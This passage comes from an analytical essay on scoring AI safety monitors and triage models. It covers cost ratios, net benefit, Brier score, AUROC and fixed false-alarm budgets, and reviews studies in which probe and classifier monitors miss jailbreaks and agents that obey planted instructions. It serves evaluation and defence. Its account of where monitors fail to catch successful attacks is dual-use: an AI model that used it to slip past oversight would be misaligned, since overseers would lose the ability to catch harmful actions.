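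The experiment could hardly have found refusal rates between 40% and 60%, because Gondil used about three wordings of each request, so the rate was almost always 0, one-third, two-thirds or 1. If a model refused at random half the time, about 75 of 100 requests would get a mixed result over three tries, but none would fall in that range. GPT-5.2 gave mixed results on 75 of the 300 requests, the two Claude models on 32 to 38, and Llama 3.1 405B on 18. Borderline cases could therefore be fairly common, at least for GPT-5.2.

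Gondil also sorted the requests into five levels of harm, with level 3 labelled "borderline" and level 4 "likely harmful". Wrong predictions were most common at level 4. For Claude Sonnet 4, 20.7% of predictions were wrong at level 4 and 9.0% at level 3. Gondil gives refusal rates of 0.3% at level 3 and 57% at level 4, so the "likely harmful" requests were closer to the models' own threshold. The higher error rate at level 4 is therefore consistent with borderline cases being important. A person's idea of a borderline request may be a poor guide to where a particular system changes its behaviour.

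GPT-5.2 also made many confident errors, giving its highest confidence rating to 80% of the predictions it got wrong. But it gave that rating to 87% of all its predictions, so the confident ones were wrong about 10% of the time and the rest about 17% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence was much more informative, since its most confident predictions were wrong 1.7% of the time and the others about 20% of the time. About two-thirds of its errors fell in the 15% of cases where it was less sure. Concentrating on uncertain cases would therefore have found most of Claude's errors but few of GPT-5.2's. However, these are errors in predicting whether a model will refuse, and a model can correctly predict that it will answer a request it should refuse.

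### Errors at the clinical extremes

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives the public advice on matters such as how soon to see a doctor. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 descriptions of patients (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Each description had 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. The tool had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three doctors classed 30 of the descriptions as clear cases with one right answer and the other 30 as "edge" cases with two acceptable answers.

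These are the results for the clear cases:

| Correct advice | Responses | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 7.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 23.1% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 51.6% |

The extremes accounted for 40% of the responses but 72% of the errors. On borderline cases, only 3 of 480 answers were less urgent than the doctors considered safe. At first sight, this is strong evidence against concentrating an evaluation on borderline cases.

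But the edge cases were much easier to get right because two of the four answers counted as correct. A program that always advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours would score 93% on the edge cases and never give unsafe advice on them, but it would miss every emergency among the clear cases.

The emergency figure also comes from only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies. In an additional test on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the tool missed none in 128 responses. A referee wrote in the published *Peer Review File* (2026) that the tool does better than first presented if the two sets are combined, which gives a miss rate of 17%. The referee added that the 960 responses amount to fewer than 960 separate tests, since most of the variations hardly affected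 the answers.

The most urgent cases can also be close to a threshold. ChatGPT Health recognised the unmistakable emergencies but missed some whose urgency depended on how the illness was likely to develop. It rated every missed emergency one level too low. The asthma case may well have been both severe and borderline, with the tool's threshold between "within 24–48 hours" and "now" set too high.

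The effect of reassurance from friends and family fits the algebra better. When statements played down or exaggerated the symptoms, the share of edge cases in which the tool changed its advice rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. But the new advice was still acceptable in 30 of the 32 responses that changed, so a small influence near a threshold can change the action without doing much harm.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found a more worrying failure in a banner that directs suicidal users to a crisis line. They tested it on 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts, and it never appeared in the 160 responses to ten of them. For one patient who had thought of a specific method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description gave only symptoms and history, but in none when it also included normal laboratory results. In these cases the banner was consistently present or absent for each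 description, so a search for inconsistent answers to the same description would have missed the problem.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* also reports that the banner appeared more often for patients who had no method in mind than for patients who did, but the evidence is weak. According to the counts in its supplement, the banner appeared in 20% of responses to the first group and 17% of responses to the second.

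### How far the triage result holds up

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six other models one version of each of the same 60 descriptions. With the original prompts, the models missed 17% of the emergencies. ChatGPT Health had missed one of the four emergencies in those versions, so much of its 52% miss rate came from the other versions.

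The researchers then rewrote the descriptions in a patient's own words. The models missed 50% of the emergencies when they could answer freely and 21% when they had to reply with a single letter. All the misses in the free answers were one level too low. A typical reply to the diabetic patient was to check glucose and ketones, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high. Two language models graded the replies under instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, and they scored such advice as "within 24–48 hours". The experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from the grading, because the models might also have given different advice when they had to choose a letter.

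The right answer for the asthma patient is disputed. Ramaswamy's three doctors relied on clinical guidelines and agreed closely across the whole set of cases, but the doctor who checked the replication did not accept that a patient who could still speak in full sentences had to go to the emergency department. The case is therefore ambiguous as well as severe, and it accounted for most of the missed emergencies behind the original study's best-known figure.

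Other triage tests differ in where errors cluster. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three newer models gave advice that was not urgent enough in 8% to 22% of high-risk respiratory cases, compared with 3% to 9% of the rest. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a model cannot underestimate the urgency of a case that belongs at the lowest level. *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model* reports that a model trained for children's emergencies correctly identified only 38.2% of the most urgent cases. But in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models generally recognised emergencies well and more often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home.

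## How are unequal costs of error turned into a score?

A count of a triage tool's errors doesn't show how many unnecessary hospital trips are as bad as one missed emergency. An evaluator who decides on that number can use it as a cost ratio, both to set the tool's threshold and to score its results.

### From costs to a threshold

Most people find it easier to compare two errors than to name a threshold. If a miss is k times as costly as a false alarm, the cost ratio is

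c = 1/(k + 1)

*Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a cancer for which a missed case is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure. The cost ratio is 1/5, so a patient should have the procedure only if the risk of cancer is above 20%.

The cost of a miss here means the extra harm compared with acting correctly. Flores and colleagues start from Angstrom's 1922 model for valuing weather warnings, in which precautions cost the same whether or not the danger is real. Suppose it costs $10 to protect a crop from frost and $100 to lose it. A false alarm wastes $10. A missed frost costs $90 more than the right decision, because protecting the crop would have cost $10 anyway. The cost ratio is therefore 10/(10 + 90), or 0.1, and the farmer should protect the crop whenever the chance of frost is above 10%.

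For a calibrated score, the best threshold is c, because allowing and blocking have the same expected loss there. The rule fails if the score isn't calibrated. Suppose c is 0.1, but only 10% of the requests that score 0.3 are harmful. The operator should then set the threshold at 0.3, assuming that higher scores still mean higher risk. Flores and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best threshold for a miscalibrated score amounts to recalibrating the score and then using c as the threshold.

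Accuracy is what remains when c is 1/2. For any cost ratio, the expected loss per case, which Flores and colleagues call regret, is

R = c × (false alarms/n) + (1 − c) × (misses/n)

where n is the number of cases. At c = 1/2 this is half the error rate, so accuracy equals 1 − 2R. Choosing the most accurate monitor therefore minimises harm only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. In criminal sentencing, as Flores and colleagues point out, that would put wrongful imprisonment on a par with wrongful release.

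### Net benefit

Net benefit builds the cost ratio into the score. At a threshold t it is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

where TP is the number of harmful cases caught and FP is the number of false alarms. The last factor is the odds of the threshold. At a threshold of 0.1 it is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one harmful case caught.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. Monitor A catches 40 of them and raises 20 false alarms, while monitor B catches 80 and raises 200.

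| | Harmful cases caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Net benefit at 0.1 | Net benefit at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 40 | 20 | 99.2% | 0.0038 | 0.0020 |
| Monitor B | 80 | 200 | 97.8% | 0.0058 | −0.0120 |

A is more accurate, but B has the higher net benefit at a threshold of 0.1. B's net benefit of 0.0058 is equivalent to catching 58 harmful requests per 10,000 requests with no false alarms. At a threshold of 0.5, where both errors are equally bad, A has the higher net benefit. B's is below zero, so the operator would be better off with no monitor than with B.

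*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the idea behind net benefit to the philosopher Charles Peirce, who valued a method of prediction by the profit from each true positive minus the loss from each false one. Dividing that value by the profit per true positive gives net benefit. Profit and loss are rarely known, so in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin asked for a threshold instead. If a patient would accept treatment at a 10% risk of disease but not at 9%, that threshold shows how he weighs unnecessary treatment against missed disease. Vickers and Elkin tried the method on models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles.

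A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, because the appropriate threshold differs between patients. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains that the plot also includes two default strategies, treating everyone and treating no one. A model is worth using only at thresholds where its net benefit is higher than that of both defaults.

For monitors A and B, the curves cross at a few points that are easy to work out by hand. B catches 40 more harmful requests than A and raises 180 more false alarms, so B is better if a miss is more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Blocking everything would catch the 20 that B misses but raise 9,700 more false alarms, so it is better than B only if a miss is more than 485 times as bad.

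| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best policy |
|---|---|
| More than 485 | Block everything |
| 4.5 to 485 | Monitor B |
| 0.5 to 4.5 | Monitor A |
| Less than 0.5 | Allow everything |

B is the right choice whether a miss is 10 or 100 times as bad as a false alarm, or anywhere in between, so an operator who is sure the ratio falls in that range doesn't need a more exact figure. If the operator thinks the ratio is about 4 or 5, they have to estimate it more carefully.

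A and B give only a yes or no. When a monitor gives a probability instead, the threshold also determines which requests count as flagged, so the monitor's true and false positives change along the curve.

The same reversals occur with real models. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and calculated their expected cost at different base rates and cost ratios. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest expected cost in most conditions. OLMo-2-7B did best when no more than 5% of content was harmful, and Gemma-2-9B did best only when harmful content was common and missing it was heavily penalized. Each benchmark supplied only about 200 items, half of them harmful, so the exact boundaries are uncertain. A low base rate also magnifies small errors in the estimated false positive rate. Even so, a table showing the best model for each base rate and cost ratio is more useful to an operator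 than a single ranking.

### When costs are known only roughly

Evaluators often have to choose a monitor before anyone has settled the cost ratio. They can average the expected loss over many possible ratios, as two familiar scores already do.

The Brier score is the average of (y − s)², where s is the monitor's score and y is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Lower is better. Take a harmful request that scores 0.3. Operators with a cost ratio below 0.3 block it and lose nothing. Operators with a higher ratio allow it and lose 1 − c. Averaged evenly over all ratios from 0 to 1, the loss is

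½ × (1 − 0.3)² = 0.245

The request's Brier score is 0.49, exactly twice as much. The same calculation works for harmless requests, so the Brier score is twice the average regret when every cost ratio counts equally. (The theorem in Flores and colleagues' main text leaves out the factor of two, but their proof includes it. It makes no difference to a ranking.)

Counting every ratio equally gives half the weight to ratios above 0.5, where a false alarm is worse than a miss, and only a tenth to ratios below 0.1, where a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who screens for weapons requests would probably want more weight on the low ratios than on the high ones.

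Log loss gives more weight to the extremes. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the monitor assigned to the correct answer, and it averages regret with a weight of

1/(c(1 − c))

This weight is 4 at a cost ratio of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.01. Suppose one monitor gives a harmful request a score of 0.01 and another gives it 0.0001. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but the log loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. The difference matters to an operator who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. At that operator's threshold of about 0.001, the first monitor would block the request and the second would let it through.

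Flores and colleagues' own contribution is a pair of scores that average only over a plausible range of ratios, from a to b. The bounded Brier score is

[mean of (y − s′)² − mean of (y − y′)²]/(b − a)

Here s′ is the monitor's score, with values below a raised to a and values above b lowered to b, and y′ is the true answer adjusted the same way. With a range of 0.05 to 0.20, scores of 0.6 and 0.9 both become 0.20, because every operator in that range would block both requests. Subtracting the second term makes a perfect monitor score zero. The bounded log loss uses the same method.

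The researchers tested the scores on models that predict breast cancer. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women above a certain risk, but guidelines differ on whether that threshold is 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One model, tuned to a threshold of 2%, had a worse ordinary Brier score than its rivals (0.0415 against 0.0263) but the best score on both bounded measures over the range from 1.66% to 3%. This is unsurprising, since the model was tuned to a threshold within that range, but an evaluator who looked only at the ordinary scores would have rejected it.

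AUROC also averages over thresholds. If scores are calibrated, it is equivalent to averaging regret over a mix of cost ratios that matches the distribution of the model's own scores. A model that gives many requests a score near 0.7 is therefore judged largely on how it would serve operators with a cost ratio near 0.7, even if there are none. Two models may also be judged on different mixes. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) warns against converting a gap in AUROC into money for a similar reason. It compares two models for a team that sees a million cases a month, where a false alarm costs $10 and a miss costs $100. When the team could act on only 5,000 cases, the model with the higher AUROC (0.770 against 0.747) caught 562 of the cases that mattered and the other caught 603, a difference of about $4,500 in favor of the model with the lower AUROC.

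### The dispute over the Brier score

Vickers, who helped invent decision curves, is also one of the Brier score's main critics. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) imagine patients having cancer surgery, a fifth of whom have cancer in nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless, but any cancer left in them will come back. The surgeon can use a specific test, which raises few false alarms, or a sensitive one, which misses few cancers.

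| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Brier score | Net benefit at 0.05 | Net benefit at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific test | 50% | 5% | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| Sensitive test | 95% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.090 |
| Treat everyone | 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0 |

The specific test has by far the best Brier score, although it misses half the cancers. At a threshold of 0.05, where a miss is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary operation, using it is worse than operating on everyone. These Brier scores treat each test result as a probability of 0 or 1. Using the actual risk after each result narrows the gap, but the specific test still scores better, at 0.117 against 0.139.

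Assel and colleagues found the same problem with models that misjudge risk. A model that overestimated everyone's risk had a worse Brier score than one that underestimated it (0.171 against 0.154). But it had a higher net benefit at a threshold of 0.05 (0.158 against 0.148), because overestimating risk is safer when missing a disease is the greater danger.

The averaging argument explains these results. The two tests tie at a cost ratio of 0.2, and the specific test is better above it. Four-fifths of the ratios that the Brier score covers are above 0.2, so the specific test gets the better score because of ratios that no surgeon would apply to this operation. Averaging regret only over ratios from 0.05 to 0.20 gives 0.093 for the specific test and 0.059 for the sensitive one, which correctly ranks the sensitive test first. Flores and colleagues reran Assel's comparisons with their bounded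 Brier score and found that its rankings closely matched those of net benefit at 5%.

The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Assel and colleagues write that they use the Brier score themselves in the early stages of building a model, and object only to using it to decide which test doctors should adopt. They acknowledge that versions with unequal penalties might work well, although they had not examined any. The bounded score is such a version, and choosing its range requires the same judgement about plausible thresholds as drawing a decision curve.

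An average over a range of cost ratios can still hide a point where the better monitor changes. Monitor B has lower average regret than monitor A between 0.05 and 0.20, but the two tie at about 0.18, and an operator whose ratio is 0.19 should choose A. A decision curve would show this, so it makes sense to plot the curve first and average only if a single number is necessary.

Flores and colleagues still object to averaging net benefit itself over thresholds. Net benefit gives every true positive a value of 1, but a man who dreads the side effects of prostate treatment gains less from a correct diagnosis than a man who doesn't mind them. Regret keeps the harm of an untreated cancer fixed and varies the burden of treatment, which makes it easier to add up across patients who disagree about that burden. This argument is limited because it assumes that an untreated cancer is equally harmful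 for everyone.

Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, recommends comparing Brier scores only within one population, a caution that also applies to comparisons between benchmarks. A model that knows every patient's exact risk has an expected Brier score of 0.25 if all the risks are 50%, and of 0 if every risk is either 0 or 100%. A monitor can therefore get a worse score simply because its test set contains more uncertain cases. The score also ignores whether a forecast is too high or too low. If the true risk is 10%, a forecast of 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.1 and a forecast of 25% has a worse one, 0.1125, but an operator who acts on risks above 5% would act correctly only on the higher forecast. Hoessly also recommends reporting calibration and a measure of usefulness, such as net benefit, alongside the Brier score.

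### How evaluators justify their weights

Most researchers never state a cost ratio. Flores and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). Among papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers, more than half of those at ICML and FAccT reported accuracy. AUROC was the most common measure at CHIL. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score, log loss or a similar measure. The survey doesn't focus on safety. It also relies on the model's reading of the papers, but the gaps are too large for occasional misreadings to explain.

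Ram's *Exposing Critical Safety Failures*, a poster at the NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI, tested four versions of Meta's Llama model and three older machine-learning methods as screens for dangerous chemicals. Its score weighted each miss as heavily as five false alarms. Some models were more than 90% accurate on a set of compounds tested against HIV but had poor weighted scores because they kept missing the positive cases.

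High accuracy is easy on data like these. In one task from Tox21, another of the five datasets, only 237 of 6,758 compounds are positive, so labelling every compound negative would be 96.5% accurate. Ram's finding that older methods often beat the language models seems solid. *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026) used a different score and found that no language model beat a random forest, a standard older method, on either the HIV data or that Tox21 task.

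The factor of five is harder to defend. Ram's abstract argues that misses are more dangerous than false alarms, but doesn't explain why they are five times as dangerous rather than three or fifty. The choice could change which of two close monitors ranks higher. With a factor of five, monitor A in the earlier example has a weighted error total of 320 and B has 300. With a factor of four, A has 260 and B has 280. The factor also means different things on different datasets. A positive compound in the HIV data is one that stops the virus from replicating, so missing it could mean overlooking a possible drug rather than letting a poison through.

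*OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), which tests whether language models can catch unsupported cancer treatments, gives reasons for the order of its weights but not for their size. Approving an unsupported treatment counts for 30 of 100 points because it could directly harm a patient. Recognising when to abstain and noticing missing information count for 20 each, and three smaller items make up the rest. A system could therefore approve 10 percentage points more of the unsupported treatments and offset this by scoring 15 percentage points higher on abstention. The stated reasons don't show that doctors would accept that trade.

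Another approach sets a separate cost for each case. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, derive costs from how far annotators' votes were from a tie, how far a case was from a decision threshold, or how confident people were in their ratings. Models with an error rate of 5% had a weighted error as low as 1.8%, because most of their mistakes were on cases that people found ambiguous. This fits the earlier result that a wrong choice close to the threshold does little avoidable harm. But a split vote doesn't measure how severe an error would be. In the ChatGPT Health study, doctors could disagree about the asthma patient and still agree that a wrong answer might kill him, so it would be a mistake to give his case a low weight.

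Chang and colleagues offer the most thorough justification in their August 2026 study of air traffic control. Besides the readback test, they had eight models extract the important items from 500 controllers' instructions, such as the aircraft's callsign, its new altitude and any condition like "after passing RIVER". The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.737 on F1, a standard measure that combines the share of the right items a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. Weighting each item by the controllers' severity ratings raised this to 0.768, because the model did slightly better on the items that mattered more.

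Chang and colleagues then scored whole actions. A weighted average of the items each action needed gave GPT-5.4 0.774. But in an average, several minor items can make up for a wrong altitude, so they also used a geometric mean:

score = exp[Σ wᵢ ln(ε + mᵢ)/Σ wᵢ]

Here wᵢ is an item's weight, mᵢ is 1 if the model got the item right and 0 if not, and ε is 0.00001, which prevents the logarithm of zero. One serious omission can now bring the score close to zero. In the paper's example, a model that gets the altitude wrong scores 0.68 on the weighted average and 0.02 on the geometric mean, while one that gets the controller's name wrong scores 0.92 and 0.39. Switching to the geometric mean lowered GPT-5.4's overall score from 0.774 to 0.541.

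The severity ratings explain little of this fall, since GPT-5.4 still scored 0.530 when Chang and colleagues gave every item the same weight. Nearly all of it comes from the geometric formula, where ε acts as an unstated weight because it sets how much an omission lowers the score. Chang and colleagues report that varying ε over four orders of magnitude left the scores unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with their own example. By the formula, the wrong controller's name would score about 0.57 if ε were 0.001 and about 0.27 if it were 0.0000001.

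Some of the lost points may not reflect danger. The scoring requires an exact match, so when a model found the right heading but attached it to a neighbouring phrase, as often happened, this counted as an omission. Making conditions optional raised GPT-5.4's geometric score to 0.713. Omitting a condition can be deadly, since an aircraft might climb too early, but marking its boundaries wrongly in a transcript may be harmless.

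The evidence for the formula comes from controllers' judgements. Controllers rated how acceptable 200 of the models' outputs would be in practice, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the geometric score, 0.59 with the weighted average and 0.44 with F1. When they chose between an output with more matching words and one that kept the safety-critical information, the geometric score matched their choice 76% of the time and the weighted average 64%. These judgements are opinions rather than accident records, and Chang and colleagues say that their weights express relative importance, not the probability of an accident. Still, Ram's abstract doesn't report any check against the judgement of people who do the job, and the reasons stated in *OpenMTB-Audit* don't include one.

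A simple count can sometimes reveal unequal errors without any weights, as in the readback test. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-plus judged whether a pilot had read an instruction back correctly with 79% and 78% accuracy. But when they also had to rate the danger, GPT-4o-mini rated it too low in 46% of cases and Qwen-plus in 5%.

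## How should a monitor be judged when few alarms can be reviewed?

An operator who can't say how many false alarms are as bad as one miss may still know how many alarms the staff can check in a day. That limit is enough to compare two monitors. If both raise the same number of false alarms, the one that catches more harmful requests has the higher net benefit, however the operator weighs misses against false alarms. But researchers often compare monitors by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the limit.

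### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a monitor checks one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, it raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. If reviewers have time for 1,000 alarms and pick them at random, they will find about nine harmful requests.

Raising the true positive rate to 100% would add only ten correct alarms, whereas halving the false positive rate would remove 5,000 false ones.

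The same monitor looks very different on a test set with more harmful requests:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 47.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service, warns that precision on a balanced test set overstates precision in deployment, so it also reports precision for base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions, assumes a base rate of 8%. It counts a monitor as informative if the monitor misses at most 25% of the bad cases and at least 70% of its alarms are correct. None of the models it tested met both conditions.

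Even that standard would be too lenient for the operator with a million requests. A monitor that barely met it would have a false positive rate of about 2.8%. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, only about one in 370 of its alarms would be correct.

### What AUROC measures

AUROC is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. It is also the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strictest to most lenient. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a third description: AUROC is one minus the average false positive rate when each harmful case's score is used in turn as the threshold.

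Most of the thresholds that AUROC averages over are useless to an operator with few reviewers. To stay within 1,000 false alarms per million requests, the operator needs a false positive rate of about 0.1%. AUROC gives the range from 0 to 0.1% the same weight as the range from 50% to 50.1%, where the monitor would raise half a million false alarms.

Suppose monitor C scores 60% of harmful requests above every harmless one, but scores the other 40% no differently from harmless requests. Its AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.80. Monitor D scores every harmful request just below the top 5% of harmless ones, so its AUROC is 0.95. If the operator can flag only 1% of harmless requests, C catches about 60% of the harmful ones and D catches none.

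*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) traces the emphasis on low false positive rates to 2022 privacy research by Carlini and colleagues. They studied attacks meant to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Some scored well on average accuracy but couldn't identify a single record at a realistic threshold.

### Scoring at a fixed budget

The alternative is to choose a false-alarm budget first. For a budget of 1%, an evaluator can run the monitor on 10,000 harmless requests and set the threshold so that it flags the 100 with the highest scores. The evaluator then measures the share of harmful requests the monitor flags at that threshold. This doesn't always work for monitors with coarse scores. If a monitor scores requests from 1 to 10 and gives 3% of harmless ones a 10, the operator has to accept a false-alarm rate of 3% or have no alarms.

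In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) scored monitors this way on twelve families of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training). They tested four monitors that look for signs of an attack inside the language model, trying each on four models. The highest average AUROC was 0.962, but none of these monitors caught more than 42% of attacks on average at a 1% budget.

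The budget also changed which monitor was best. On Llama 3, the monitor with an AUROC of 0.962 caught 17% of attacks at the 1% budget, while a simple probe with an AUROC of 0.938 caught 42%. At a 5% budget, the first monitor caught more, 74% to the probe's 68%.

A monitor stays within its false-alarm budget only if the harmless requests used to set its threshold resemble live traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% budget on 200 curated instructions, then tested them on prompts from real users. One monitor's false positive rate rose to between 12% and 27%, depending on the model. On Llama 2, the simple probe appeared to catch 95% of attacks, but it also flagged 20% of real users' harmless prompts. Setting the threshold on real prompts lowered the false positive rate to 4% and the share of attacks caught to 71%.

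### Alarms per task

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a monitor can raise an alarm at any of them. If the monitor flags 5% of harmless steps and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a ten-step task is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

If a monitor has a 5% false positive rate per step and its errors are independent, a harmless task with 20 steps has a 64% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. To keep that chance at 5% over ten steps, the operator would need a false positive rate of about 0.5% per step.

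The steps of a real task are rarely independent. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a 5% false alarm rate per step could mean anything from 5% to 50% per ten-step task. The rate per task would be 5% if the same harmless tasks set off the monitor at every step, and 50% if no task set it off twice. An evaluator therefore has to count alarms by task, since reviewers normally have to look at the whole task. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) similarly counts an alarm at any step of a safe sequence as a false alarm.

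Counting by task can also overstate a monitor's performance, because an alarm at any step of a harmful task counts as a catch, even if it comes after the damage. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) gave a monitor credit only if its first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. Their own monitors had an AUROC of 0.95 on attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, but under the stricter rule every monitor tested did poorly on these attacks.

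### Why 59 harmless cases

An evaluator with only a few harmless cases can't be sure that a threshold keeps to its budget. The most cautious choice is to set the threshold at the highest score among those cases and flag only what scores higher. This breaks a 5% budget only if none of the cases came from the highest-scoring 5% of all harmless cases. With m independent cases, the chance of that is

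0.95ᵐ

which is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence in a 5% budget therefore needs at least 59 harmless cases. By the same formula, a 10% budget needs 29, a 1% budget needs 299 and a 0.1% budget needs 2,995.

These are the minimums for certifying any threshold, and a threshold based on so few cases may be so strict that the monitor catches very little. More cases allow a lower threshold. With 100 harmless cases, for example, the evaluator can set it at the second-highest score for a 5% budget. The cases must also be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one case, and they must come from the same mix as live traffic. *Beyond AUROC* had enough cases, but its 200 curated instructions did not match that mix.

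### Gao's audit

In October 2026 Gao used this method to audit monitors based on activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. The audit covered four tasks, with budgets of 5% and 10%. The first two rows below show monitors that combine a probe with a text-based classifier, and the other two show probes alone.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught at the 5% budget | Actual false alarms |
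|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% |
| Whether a model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.922 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 |
| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.874 | No certified threshold | None |

The first monitor's 64% is partly due to too little data. Gao had only 69 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold, so the threshold had to be the highest score among them, and the monitor used only about an eighth of its 5% false-alarm budget. The threshold set for a 10% budget caught 74% with an actual false-alarm rate of 2.3%, so a threshold that used the full 5% would have caught at least 74% on this test set.

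The third row is the most striking, but its two figures measure different things. The agent made ten attempts at each task. The AUROC of 0.922 is for single attempts, whereas the 38 in "0 of 38" are tasks in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction at least once. This monitor was also secondary. Gao's main probe, which had an AUROC of 0.80 when scored by task, caught 2 of the 38. The sample is also small. Catching none of 38 is consistent with a true catch rate as high as 9%, and Gao, who had planned for at least 40 such tasks, labels the evidence insufficient.

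The main probe did worse at the 10% budget because it raised too many false alarms. It caught 20 of the 38 tasks but wrongly flagged 14 of 75, or 19%. If the test tasks had come from the same mix as those used to set the threshold, the chance of so many false alarms would have been about 0.2%, so the threshold probably failed because the tasks were different.

For the web agent, Gao had 23 independent harmless cases, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% budget. The monitor therefore raised no alarms. Gao rightly doesn't count the absence of false alarms as a success.

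None of the monitors met the requirement Gao had set in advance for this project, which was to catch 80% at both budgets. But the audit doesn't show that activation probes fail in general. Adding a probe to the text-based classifier raised the share of high-stakes requests caught at the 5% budget from 38% to 64%. The four tasks are not a random sample, and two of the analyses reused data whose earlier results Gao had seen. Gao also didn't measure what reviews cost or how much harm an alarm would prevent. The third row doesn't predict results for an agent that tries once, because Gao used ten attempts per task as a stress test.

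### Requests the model would have answered

A monitor can stay within its review budget and catch many harmful requests but still prevent little harm if the model would have refused those requests anyway. Three 2026 studies tested for this.

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful requests, first in plain form and then as jailbreaks. Harmful answers rose from 5 to 27. Before the model replied, a classifier scored each prompt for harmfulness using the model's internal attention patterns. The score's AUROC was 0.803 for telling harmful jailbreaks from harmless requests in the same disguise. But for telling the 27 jailbreaks that worked from the 73 that failed, it was 0.220, meaning that a successful attack scored higher than a failed one only 22% of the time.

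They then set a threshold for a 5% budget, which produced actual false alarms of 5.7%:

| Jailbreak attempts | Number | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have failed | 73 | 31 | 42.5% |
| Would have succeeded | 27 | 4 | 14.8% |

The filter reduced harmful answers only from 27 to 23, although an ordinary evaluation would report that it caught 35% of attacks. It still did better than blocking requests at random at the same rate, which would have stopped one or two of the 27.

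Automated judges decided which answers were harmful, and a second judge counted only 14 of the original 27 successes and no others, although the AUROC was again 0.220. The reversal did not appear on Mistral, which answered 68% of the harmful requests even in plain form. There, successful and failed attacks had similar scores. The internal features seem to contain the information needed to do better. When Luo and colleagues used the same features to train a classifier on whether attacks had worked, its AUROC was 0.930 on these jailbreaks and 0.725 on a separate collection.

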